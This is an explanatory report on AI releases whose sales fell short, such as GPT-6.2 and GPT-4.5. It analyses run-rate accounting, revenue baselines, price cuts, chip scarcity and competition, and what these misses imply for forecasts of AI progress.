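# Frontier AI releases that sold poorly, and what they say about AI timelines

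## How AI companies sell their models, and which releases sold poorly

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the world's most capable AI models and sell access to them. Several times a year, each company releases a new model, a product that runs on one, or a new price tier. Sales across the industry have grown very fast since 2023, but some releases brought in little money or lost their users within months, and OpenAI withdrew several of these. A release is a miss if its paid use or revenue falls clearly below the maker's plan or the existing trend.

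Poor sales matter outside the AI industry because they can affect timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level, such as automating most remote work. If strong sales are evidence that AI has become useful, then a flagship model that few people will pay for seems to be evidence that it has not. But that depends on why customers didn't buy it, which nobody can judge without knowing how companies make money from their models.

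### Tokens, subscriptions and contracts

Developers buy access through an API, a paid interface that lets their software send requests to a model. The seller charges by the token, a unit of text equal to roughly three quarters of an English word, and usually charges more for tokens the model writes than for those it reads. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, a request with a 10,000-token document and a 2,000-token answer costs ten cents. An AI agent working through a programming task may send hundreds of such requests, and Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* explains that each step adds to the seller's revenue. API customers typically don't commit to buying anything the next month, and they can often switch models by changing little more than a name in their code, so a weak release should show up first in API sales.

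Consumers mostly pay a flat monthly fee instead. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month and ChatGPT Pro $200. Anthropic charges $20 for Claude Pro and $100 to $200 for Claude Max, according to the investor InterCapital. Premium tiers, which cost about $100 a month or more, offer heavier use or stronger models. Because the fee is flat, a release available only by subscription earns money by persuading people to sign up, move up a tier or stay. Heavier use by existing subscribers raises the seller's costs but not its income.

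Large firms can also sign contracts with a fixed minimum spend in return for cheaper tokens. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, citing the prospectus for the company's stock market listing, that Anthropic has been pushing customers towards these contracts. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, which is less than it took in that quarter. Morningstar's analyst calls the rest of its income "repeatable but not necessarily contractual."

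OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on different sources of revenue. *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, multiplied OpenAI's 35 million consumer subscribers in July 2025 by the $20 monthly price to estimate that they brought in at least $8.4 billion a year, or 70% of OpenAI's revenue at the time. At Anthropic, businesses that paid by usage supplied about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn. A new model that programmers dislike would therefore hurt Anthropic's sales sooner than it would have hurt OpenAI's in 2025.

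AI companies have a cost that ordinary software companies mostly lack. Every answer requires inference, which means running a trained model on expensive chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers, against revenue of $16.3 billion, so about 15 cents of each dollar went on inference. It spent another $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models. Inference can cost much more when a model is unusually large or a subscriber is unusually active.

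Compute, meaning chips and time on them, is also scarce enough to distort prices. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company blamed the loss mainly on $2.0 billion of charges for a donation programme and $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which cost significantly more than the same capacity would have under multi-year deals. A company in that position has a reason to charge a high price for a model that uses a lot of compute, or to withdraw it, even when some customers want it.

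### Run rates and how they mislead

Most public figures for AI sales are run rates. A run rate takes the revenue of a recent period, often a month, and scales it up to a full year. Anthropic's formula, which Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, describes from the company's listing documents, is

run rate = 13 × (usage fees of the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription fees)

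OpenAI does something similar, combining its income from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. The company declined to explain its method to Forlini (2026) for *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

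A fast-growing company's run rate is much higher than its revenue for the year. If monthly sales climb in equal steps from $100 million in January to $400 million in December, the run rate in December is $4.8 billion, but sales for the year are $3 billion. Real companies show a similar gap. Anthropic booked $4.585 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026), and ended that year with a run rate of about $9 billion. OpenAI expected to book around $35 billion in 2026 and to end the year with a run rate near $70 billion, according to *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* (董), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting from October 2026. The gap isn't improper, but it means that a comparison should never mix run rates with annual revenue.

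Annualizing revenue from a short period also magnifies temporary swings. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the run rate of ChatGPT's advertising business at $3 billion after Cyber Monday, 30 November 2026. It had been $2 billion before the holiday period, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Anthropic warns investors that its own run rate can swing with holiday usage, that nobody has independently verified it, and that it may include money from customers it later finds have broken its usage policies.

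Many businesses buy Claude or GPT models through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, which keeps a cut. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 this way. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI, on certain partner sales, records only its own share. Both methods comply with US accounting rules, and the choice depends on which party controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product.

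The choice of accounting method makes a large difference to reported sales. In September 2026 several outlets reported a run rate of $70 billion for OpenAI. That figure came from investor material that restated OpenAI's sales using Anthropic's method; under OpenAI's own method, it was $50 billion. Anyone comparing the $70 billion with a later figure of $50 billion would have wrongly concluded that sales had collapsed. There is no dependable way to convert between the two methods. 董 reports that investors who tried to develop one concluded that they lacked the information.

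### Revenue since 2023

Subject to those cautions, OpenAI's run rate rose from about $210 million at the start of 2023, a few weeks after it launched ChatGPT, to $1 billion that August, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. Anthropic brought in $41 million in 2023, its first year of commercial sales. The table gives run rates from then on. The combined figures through August 2026 come from *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI newsletter. They may not equal the sum of the other two columns because the underlying reports have different dates.

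| When | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $1.6 to $2 billion | $0.1 billion (October) | $2.1 billion |
| Start of 2025 | $5 billion | $0.9 to $1 billion | $6.5 billion |
| End of 2025 | $19 billion (mid-December) | $9 billion | $30 billion |
| August 2026 | over $40 billion | $65 billion (end of July) | $105 billion |
| Latest | $50 billion (end of November 2026) | $81 billion (31 October 2026) | about $131 billion (simple sum) |

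The two companies' combined sales roughly tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and had grown another 3.5-fold by August 2026. According to You and Bye, technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue rarely even double it in a year. Anthropic accounted for most of the 2026 growth. Its announcements, collected by the programmer Willison (2026), put its run rate above $30 billion in early April and above $47 billion in May.

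The newest figures suggest that growth slowed in the autumn. The total rose by a quarter in roughly three months, from $105 billion to about $131 billion, which would compound to a little under 2.5-fold over a year. The pace from January to August would have compounded to 7.5-fold. The dates are too imprecise for these multiples to be reliable, and the totals mix two ways of counting cloud sales, but Anthropic clearly grew faster than OpenAI. Anthropic added about $10 billion in October alone, by Ehsan's calculation, while OpenAI ended November roughly where it had been two months earlier.

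Booked revenue is more reliable, where it is available. Anthropic's was $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. OpenAI is still private and doesn't publish its accounts, but its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, up nearly 50% on the previous quarter, according to a person familiar with its finances cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That growth is consistent with the flat autumn, since the quarter ended just as the flat stretch began.

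Forecasters watch these numbers because buyers pay for usefulness, which benchmarks measure only indirectly. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, typically in coding, science or mathematics, and a model can improve on it without becoming much more valuable to anyone. In a US poll by Epoch AI, the most common use of AI, reported by 58% of recent users, was looking up information, which is quite different from what the best-known benchmarks test. Revenue reflects how many people use AI, how intensively they use it, and whether they think it is worth the money. You and Bye therefore treat the almost $10 billion a month that customers were paying the two companies as a real-world measure of how useful the models are. But revenue probably misses a good deal of useful work done through free accounts. In the same poll, 36% of recent users had used AI to help with their work, but only about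 18% said their employer provided a chatbot.

### The releases and the possible explanations

The table lists the main cases. Operator and ChatGPT agent are computer-use agents, which control a browser or desktop by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Sora is a video generator with its own social app.

| Release | Date | Price | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Pro | December 2024 | $200 a month | Subscribers used it so heavily that OpenAI at first lost money on it |
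| Operator | January 2025 | Only with ChatGPT Pro at launch | OpenAI folded it into ChatGPT agent in July 2025 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | $75 per million tokens read, $150 per million written | OpenAI gave notice in April 2025 and removed it from the API in July |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Part of paid ChatGPT plans, from $20 a month | Most early users reportedly stopped using it within months |
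| Sora 2 and the Sora app | September 2025 | Free app; API charged by the second of video | OpenAI gave notice in March 2026 that the API would close in September |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | By the token, and in paid ChatGPT plans | OpenAI's run rate stayed near $50 billion, reportedly about 20% below plan |

These cases are a biased sample. All come from OpenAI, and they are known only because OpenAI closed the product or someone talked to a reporter. A release that sold poorly at another company would go unnoticed if the company kept offering it and nobody talked to the press.

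A closure doesn't prove poor sales either. OpenAI routinely retires old models, and *Deprecations*, its public list of retirements, allows as little as two weeks' notice for models with "preview" in their names, as GPT-4.5 had. But GPT-4.5's short time in the API stands out. It lasted less than five months, compared with nineteen for o1-pro, an even more expensive OpenAI model from March 2025 that was retired with a batch of other old models.

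Seven explanations could account for a miss:

- The price was too high for what the release added, and more people would have bought it for less.
- Chips were scarce, so the company rationed the release, priced it to hold demand down, or gave the capacity to something else.
- The release could do the task but failed too often for people to rely on it.
- It lacked an ability that the work required, and no discount would have made up for that.
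- It worked, but diffusion was slow: people and firms had not yet learned of it, reorganised around it or got permission to use it.
- Its purpose was unclear, and customers could not tell what they should use it for.
- A rival, or another model from the same company, did the job better or more cheaply.

Several of these causes can apply at once, and one can contribute to another. For example, scarce chips raise the price, and an agent that fails half the time leaves its users unsure what to use it for.

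## Deciding whether a release fell short: GPT-6.2

On 3 December 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's sales had stopped growing. Its unnamed sources blamed the weak debut of GPT-6.2, the flagship model OpenAI had released on 17 November. They were claiming both that OpenAI had sold less than it planned and that GPT-6.2 was the main reason. The evidence for the shortfall is good, but the evidence that GPT-6.2 caused it is much weaker, because sales seem to have stalled weeks before the model's release.

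Separating claims like these takes four steps:

1. Choose a measure of uptake: revenue, paying users, tokens or retention (the share of new users who are still using a product after a set time).
2. Choose a baseline, which is the level the measure would have reached if things had gone as expected. It can come from the company's plan, its past growth or the growth in its models' abilities.
3. Check the dates. A release can rarely explain a shortfall that began before it.
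4. Find out where the missing customers went. Some may have moved to a cheaper model from the same company, and others to a rival.

### Measures of uptake

AI companies rarely publish revenue, the obvious measure of a release's success, for individual models. OpenAI's $50 billion run rate covers all its subscriptions and API models, so outsiders can't tell from it how much GPT-6.2 brought in. Forecasters have to infer the model's revenue response, meaning the difference between OpenAI's actual revenue and what it would have been without the model, from that total.

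Counts of paying users move more slowly, because subscribers pay by the month and someone who tries a new model and hates it can still be counted for weeks. OpenAI had more than 100 million subscribers and 1.2 billion weekly users on 10 November, according to remarks by its finance chief, Sarah Friar, reported in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026). That is nearly three times the 35 million subscribers it had in July 2025.

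Token counts would be misleading for GPT-6.2. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. If that is right, customers could get more work done while the token count fell. A model stuck in a loop, on the other hand, would raise the count while achieving nothing. Retention would be more informative, but it takes months to measure, and GPT-6.2 is less than three weeks old.

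That leaves total revenue, which is only useful if its definition stays the same over time, and OpenAI's has changed. In August 2026 several outlets put OpenAI's run rate above $40 billion. As Dina (2026) explains in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, that figure included money from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models to cloud customers, which OpenAI had stopped receiving around April.

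Estimates that mix definitions of run rate can be far off. An article by 赵, *OpenAI年化收入提速，CFO内部喊话：7月一个月顶过整个二季度*, repeated a calculation that OpenAI's run rate was $42 billion at the end of June and close to $60 billion a month later. Friar has since said the run rate grew 70% between the end of June and the end of September, when it was about $50 billion. That implies a June figure of around $29 billion under OpenAI's current definition.

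### Baselines from plans and past growth

OpenAI told investors in October that it expected a run rate of at least $70 billion by the end of the year, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Dina. Steady growth from $50 billion at the end of September to $70 billion at the end of December would have put the run rate at about $63 billion at the end of November. The actual figure of $50 billion is 20% below that, which matches the shortfall in the *Journal*'s report.

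The agreement is reassuring because only one of the *Journal*'s sources gave the 20% figure, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026). It also helps with an ambiguity in the coverage. Some outlets describe the 20% as a shortfall against the target for the whole fourth quarter, but if that target was the $70 billion for the end of December, the gap would be 29%.

The plan is an unreliable baseline, though, because OpenAI gave it to investors while trying to raise money from them and so had a reason to aim high. Missing an ambitious target by 20% could still be a good result.

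Past growth is a benchmark that doesn't depend on anyone's ambitions. OpenAI's run rate rose about 3.1-fold in a year, from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion in August 2026, according to You and Bye. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) describes the August 2026 figure as roughly double that of the end of 2025, which is also about threefold a year. Booked revenue grew at a similar rate, with the third quarter nearly three times its level a year earlier.

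But OpenAI's growth has been uneven. Its revenue rose only 18% in the second quarter of 2026, to $6.7 billion, and then almost 50% in the third, to $10 billion, as Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The leaked figures are consistent with each other. Friar said that in the third quarter sales to businesses doubled, sales to consumers grew 20%, and each supplied half the total, or $5 billion. Those growth rates imply second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, which matches what the *Journal* reported at the time.

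The table shows what OpenAI would have reached by the end of November at each growth rate, starting from $50 billion at the end of September.

| Baseline | Growth assumed | Expected run rate, end of November | Shortfall at $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-quarter pace | 18% a quarter | $56 billion | 10% |
| Pace of the past year | 3.1-fold a year | $60 billion | 17% |
| OpenAI's plan | $70 billion by the end of December | $63 billion | 20% |
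| Third-quarter pace | 70% a quarter | $71 billion | 30% |

The comparison is a little rough because the first row uses growth in booked revenue and the last uses growth in the run rate. Still, OpenAI fell short on all four rows in October and November, including the one based on its slowest recent quarter.

The two flat months look less alarming over a longer period. OpenAI's run rate was about $29 billion at the end of June and grew 1.7-fold in the five months that followed, even with the last two flat. That is about 3.6-fold a year, which is faster than its trend. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) gives third-quarter growth as 77%, which would make the five-month figure even higher. OpenAI may have signed up some customers in the summer that it would otherwise have won in the autumn, and two months of data can't rule that out.

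### A baseline from capability

Forecasters have another way to set expectations. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for a model's abilities, built from many benchmarks. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, fitted a curve relating the index to the revenue of the leading AI developer. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points, so on this fit a gain of x points should multiply revenue by

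10^(x/15)

One point predicts 17% more revenue, three points predict 58% more, and 15 points predict ten times as much.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the larger of the two GPT-6.2 models, came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, according to 钛媒体's *GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机*. The AI Futures Project estimates that the index has been rising about 15 points a year, or 3.1 points every 75 days. If GPT-6.2 improved by exactly that much, the fit predicts that OpenAI's run rate should have grown by a factor of 10^(3.1/15), or about 1.6, from $50 billion to about $80 billion. That is well above even OpenAI's own target for the end of December, so missing it would not in itself be a bad result.

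The prediction is so high partly because the fit follows whichever company is in the lead, and the lead changed hands. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue for the first time in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI's revenue grew only about 3.1-fold in a year. If the index rose 15 points over that year, a tenfold rise in its revenue would correspond to about 30 points. With that slope, a 3.1-point gain in the index predicts a 26% rise in revenue, to $63 billion.

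This is almost the same as OpenAI's plan, but it doesn't independently support the plan because it is just the yearly trend again, applied to 75 days. The index and AI revenue have both climbed fairly steadily for years, along with the supply of chips, the size of sales teams and the number of people who have heard of ChatGPT. A fit over the whole period attributes all the revenue growth to capability, whatever caused it. The AI Futures Project itself warns that the fit leaves out other drivers of revenue, such as how much compute goes to inference and the profit companies make on it. You and Bye expect that revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because people would still be adopting existing models.

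The fit is also too coarse to judge one release. OpenAI's whole shortfall against its plan is equivalent to about 1.5 ECI points, so a small error in scoring GPT-6.2 could make that shortfall appear or disappear. The leading developer's run rate has grown at least 40-fold since the end of 2023, and a curve can fit growth that large very well and still be off by 20% in any given quarter. An error of that size matters little for forecasting the next several years, but it makes the curve almost useless for assessing two weeks of sales.

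### Did the stall begin before the release?

Consumers and businesses both spent less than OpenAI expected in October and in November, according to the account of the *Journal*'s story in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles*. GPT-6.2 was on sale for only the last 14 days of November, so the October shortfall came before its release.

On a steady path to $70 billion, OpenAI would have had a run rate of just under $60 billion when GPT-6.2 launched on 17 November. If sales were flat from the end of September, about three-quarters of the eventual $13 billion gap already existed that day. GPT-6.2 could have caused most of the gap only if sales grew roughly on plan until mid-November and then fell by about a sixth in two weeks. None of the reports describes such a pattern, although none gives weekly figures that would rule it out.

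The press coverage sounds more conclusive than it is. Forlini writes that the model was "at least partially" to blame, and the *Guardian* article excerpted in Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026) blames it for most of the trouble. Landymore writes that the disappointing debut was largely responsible. All three retell the same *Journal* story, so they add no evidence to it. The *Journal*'s sources may have known things that would explain the dates, but the retellings don't include them.

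GPT-6.2 could have hurt sales before its release. OpenAI's plan may have assumed that the model would come out earlier. 钛媒体 wrote the day after the launch that countless people had been pressing for it. A late release would leave October's sales short of the plan, but because of OpenAI's schedule rather than how customers received the model. Some firms may also have put off new projects until they could try it. Both explanations are speculative.

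OpenAI's sales responded quickly to new products in the summer. Friar told staff that the company had added more to its run rate in July than in the whole second quarter, according to a CNBC report that 赵 summarises. She and the chairman, Bret Taylor, credited the GPT-5.6 models, the new ChatGPT Work agent for businesses and the programming tool Codex. So a well-received release can plausibly lift OpenAI's sales within a month, and December's figures should be much more informative about GPT-6.2 than November's. But even in July, nobody outside the company could tell how much of the growth came from the models and how much from the two products built on them.

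### Better benchmarks, unhappy testers

Neither limited availability nor a price increase explains the weak start. OpenAI offered both versions, Astra and the smaller Sol, to Plus, Pro, business and education customers and through the API on the first day, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than GPT-6 Astra. Sol costs $2 and $10, the same as the previous version.

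OpenAI's benchmark results were also strong. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). It beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at a twentieth of the cost, though Fable's result excludes nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work at a computer, it scored 9 percentage points more than its predecessor. OpenAI chose which results to publicise, but it would be hard to argue from them that its models had stopped improving.

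Early testers complained that GPT-6.2 went round in unproductive loops, stopped before finishing and gave confusing answers, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*. One tester quoted by Forlini "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for programming, but was delighted with GPT-6.2's computer use.

The scores and the complaints can both be accurate. A benchmark typically grades only the finished work and averages the results. A programmer supervising the model also cares about how often they have to step in, whether its explanations make sense and how long it takes to notice that it has gone wrong, so two models with the same average score can differ a lot in how tiring they are to work with. Testers who publish reviews are mostly heavy users, and many are programmers, so their complaints are most relevant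 to the part of the market where Anthropic is strongest. Those complaints are poor evidence about why ordinary ChatGPT subscribers spent less than expected.

OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed improvements it made just before launch, but accepted that the experience of using the model could be better. If the late changes fixed the main problems, use should recover once people try the current version. If the complaints continue, poor reliability or a better rival becomes the more likely explanation. In either case, the model came out on 17 November, so complaints about it can't explain what happened in October.

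### How falling prices can hide growing use

A customer who is unimpressed with Astra can switch to Sol, a much cheaper OpenAI model. On FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark from Cognition, Sol came within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost. On another test, LifeVal, it beat the previous flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at about a seventh of the cost. OpenAI says that many of its employees use Sol by default, according to Newsroom America. So anyone paying for GPT-6 Astra in October had a good reason to switch to Sol in November.

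That kind of switch is bad for revenue even when the customer is pleased. Suppose a task costs 15% as much on the new model, which is close to the one-seventh that OpenAI reports on LifeVal. The customer's spending stays level only if they run about 6.7 times as many tasks (1/0.15). If they run five times as many, OpenAI's income from them falls by a quarter.

The same applies to customers who upgrade from the old Astra to the new one. Token prices fell by 20%, but the cost of a task on Agents' Last Exam fell by more than two-thirds, because the new model needs fewer tokens and OpenAI cut the price of cached input (text the model has already processed) by 60%. If the cost of ordinary work fell as much, customers would have to run more than three times as many tasks to spend as much as before.

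Only some customers need to switch for growth to disappear. Imagine that customers run 20% more tasks than before, and that a fifth of all the work moves to a model costing 15% as much. Revenue becomes

1.2 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.15) ≈ 1.0

so the total is flat although customers are using AI a fifth more. That would account for the whole difference between OpenAI's $50 billion and the $60 billion implied by its yearly trend.

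This explanation fits the dates better than the one about GPT-6.2's reception, because OpenAI had been releasing cheaper models before November. Keverenge cites GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra as recent examples of OpenAI's effort to offer flagship-level intelligence for much less money. Customers could have been switching to these models throughout October.

This explanation has two problems. First, about half of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumers, who mostly pay a flat fee that doesn't fall when the model gets cheaper. If only the business half was affected, about two-fifths of its work would have had to move within two months, which is a lot. Cheaper models could still slow consumer sales a little, because the same plan now covers more tasks and fewer people need to upgrade. Second, OpenAI also cut prices aggressively in the third quarter, according to The Straits Times, and its revenue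 grew by nearly half, so use must have risen faster than prices fell. A sudden end to that pattern in October would need its own explanation.

OpenAI could settle this by publishing the number of tasks its customers complete, or the split of revenue between its models. Until it does, outsiders can't tell from a flat run rate whether customers are doing less work or paying less for the same work. The difference matters a great deal for a forecast of AI progress, because doing the same work for a seventh of the price is an advance.

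### Did customers leave for Anthropic or Google?

Anthropic is the most likely destination for customers who left. Its run rate rose from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October. Ehsan calculates that about $10 billion of the increase came in October alone, so Anthropic must have added only about $6 billion in August and September together, or $3 billion a month. OpenAI, by contrast, grew very fast in the third quarter and was flat in October and November.

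One would expect this if many businesses were moving their spending back and forth between the two companies. In the summer, spending seems to have shifted towards OpenAI. Taylor told staff that heavy users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, were running up large bills and looking for alternatives, according to 赵. By October, some of them may have been returning to Anthropic, or new customers may have been choosing Anthropic first.

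The timing is only suggestive, however, because Anthropic's figures fluctuate for other reasons and no source has traced individual customers from one company to the other. The two companies also count cloud sales differently, so a customer who switches can add more to Anthropic's total than it removes from OpenAI's. Disappointment with GPT-6.2 can't explain Anthropic's October jump, because the model hadn't come out yet.

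Google is a weaker candidate. Forlini reports that its Neon model has been gaining market share, according to data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach many companies' models through one API. But Neon came out only in late November, too late to have affected most of the period. OpenRouter's customers also probably switch models more readily than a large firm with a contract, since they chose a service designed for switching. Forlini also mentions Amazon's open model, Ergo, but it arrived in December, so it can't have played a part.

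The evidence suggests that OpenAI fell short from October onwards, and competition from Anthropic and falling prices are plausible causes. GPT-6.2 may have made the last two weeks of November worse, or at least failed to improve them. It is still unclear whether the model itself was a commercial failure, so forecasters should be skeptical of headlines that call it one.

### One company's miss and the rest of the industry

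Investors reacted as though the news were about AI as a whole. On Friday 4 December the chipmaker Nvidia fell 8% and CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity for AI, fell 12%. South Korea's Kospi index lost 5.2% and Japan's Nikkei 2.7%. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest backers, also fell sharply.

Those falls are hard to interpret because investors had another reason to sell. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had faced hostile questions at a US Senate hearing the day before, and Chris Beauchamp, an analyst at the trading firm IG, linked the sell-off to both events.

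Share prices have also misled people about OpenAI's sales before. On 8 October the Nasdaq index fell 1.25%, Oracle 5.5% and CoreWeave 8%, after the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion rather than the expected $70 billion. Mills explained the same day that the gap came from the two ways of counting partner sales. Customers had not cut their spending. Technology futures, which are bets on where share prices will open, recovered the next morning, according to Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026).

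Even a justified fall in these shares needn't mean that demand for AI is weak. OpenAI has reportedly committed to spending about $750 billion on compute by the end of the decade, according to 박. If it can't pay, its suppliers will lose orders, however useful the models are and however well its rivals are doing. Anthropic's shares are a better indicator of demand, because Anthropic sells much the same thing to much the same customers as OpenAI. They were roughly flat that Friday. They should have fallen if investors had concluded that businesses were losing interest in AI, though they should have risen if investors thought OpenAI's customers were all moving to Anthropic.

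Booked revenue is a better guide than share prices. The table gives both companies' quarterly revenue for 2026. OpenAI's first-quarter figure is inferred from its 18% growth in the second quarter, and the totals are approximate because the companies count cloud sales differently.

| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined | Combined growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | about $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion | about $10.4 billion | |
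| Second | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $18.3 billion | 76% |
| Third | $10 billion | $17.0 billion | $27.0 billion | 47% |

OpenAI had a poor second quarter by its own standards, yet the combined total grew by 75%. In the third quarter, OpenAI's sales accelerated while combined growth slowed. Judging the industry by OpenAI's results would have been misleading about its direction both times.

The industry does seem to be growing more slowly than early in 2026. The two companies' combined run rate nearly doubled in the first three months, to around $55 billion, and then took about four months to double again, as You and Bye noted in August. But that slowdown began long before GPT-6.2, and growth remained faster than in 2025. A two-month stall at the smaller of the two companies adds little to the slowdown.

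Anthropic's results for November and December will be a better test. If Anthropic also stalled, the most likely explanation would be something that affected both companies, such as weaker demand or falling prices across the market. If it kept adding close to $10 billion a month, businesses were still buying more AI in the autumn of 2026, but from someone other than OpenAI.

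## Checking price and scarce chips: GPT-4.5

OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, 137 days after releasing it. It was the company's largest model at the time, and some of the developers who used it asked OpenAI to raise the price instead of removing it. There were probably few of them. A typical request cost about 26 times as much as with GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model, and the answers were only somewhat better. A shortage of chips helps explain both the high price and the removal, but the cost of keeping such a large model loaded explains very little.

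### From research preview to shutdown

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. It had built the model mainly by scaling up pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, rather than by training it to reason step by step before answering, as it had with o1. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) cites two former employees who said that OpenAI had originally intended to call the model GPT-5, but that the model never showed a big enough improvement across the board.

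When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was out of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and would add tens of thousands the following week, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of GPT-4.5, a ‘Different Kind of Intelligence’*. Until then, only Pro subscribers could use GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT, but developers on any paid API plan got access immediately.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) also warned developers that the company was still deciding whether to keep the model in the API. It called GPT‑4.5 a research preview and "not a replacement for GPT‑4o". OpenAI asked developers to report any uses for which the model had unique value. A cautious firm would have hesitated to build a product on a model that might soon be withdrawn, so the warning itself may have reduced sales.

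OpenAI took 46 days to decide. On 14 April it launched a much cheaper model, GPT-4.1, and gave three months' notice that it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API. In *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, OpenAI said it was doing this because GPT-4.1 performed similarly or better on many important tasks, at much lower cost and with lower latency. Ammon News quotes the company as saying it also wanted "to prioritize building future models." VentureBeat (2025) reported that a reminder email in June upset developers who had missed the first announcement. API access ended on 14 July.

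GPT-4.5 lasted much longer in ChatGPT. OpenAI removed it when GPT-5 arrived in August 2025 but restored it within days, for Pro subscribers only. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes Altman's explanation: "it costs a lot of GPUs." OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 27 June 2026, sixteen months after its release. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list it as one of several older models "with limited usage". By then, subscribers could reach it only through a settings menu and OpenAI had released several newer generations, so its limited use in 2026 is poor evidence of what people wanted in early 2025.

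### How much did developers use it?

OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's API revenue or a sales target for it, so the claims that developers used it little and that it sold below expectations are both inferences. The best public evidence comes from OpenRouter, which publishes some of its traffic data.

OpenRouter's *OpenAI: GPT-4.5 (Preview)* (2025) lists the 20 public apps that used the model most in one undated week. Together they used about 80 million tokens. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) reports that OpenRouter was handling more than 250 billion tokens a day across all models by April 2025, or about 1.75 trillion a week. On those figures, GPT-4.5 had around 0.005% of the traffic.

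But token share understates sales of an expensive model. In *GPT-4.5 is live in the API!*, OpenAI told developers to expect an average cost of $68 per million tokens, so those 80 million tokens were worth about $5,400. Fradkin estimates OpenRouter's total sales at over $200,000 a day, or $1.4 million a week. GPT-4.5's share of spending was therefore about 0.4%, which is still small but roughly 85 times its share of tokens.

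People seem to have been much more willing to pay for GPT-4.5 when they were asking a few questions than when a program was sending hundreds of requests. Cline, an AI agent that writes code, used 9.6 million GPT-4.5 tokens in the week OpenRouter recorded. In a week of April 2025, it used about 315 billion tokens across all the models in Fradkin's data, so GPT-4.5 had about 0.003% of its traffic. In OpenRouter's own chatroom, where people type questions by hand, GPT-4.5 had about 0.12%, or 40 times as much. The two weeks may not be the same, but the dates alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

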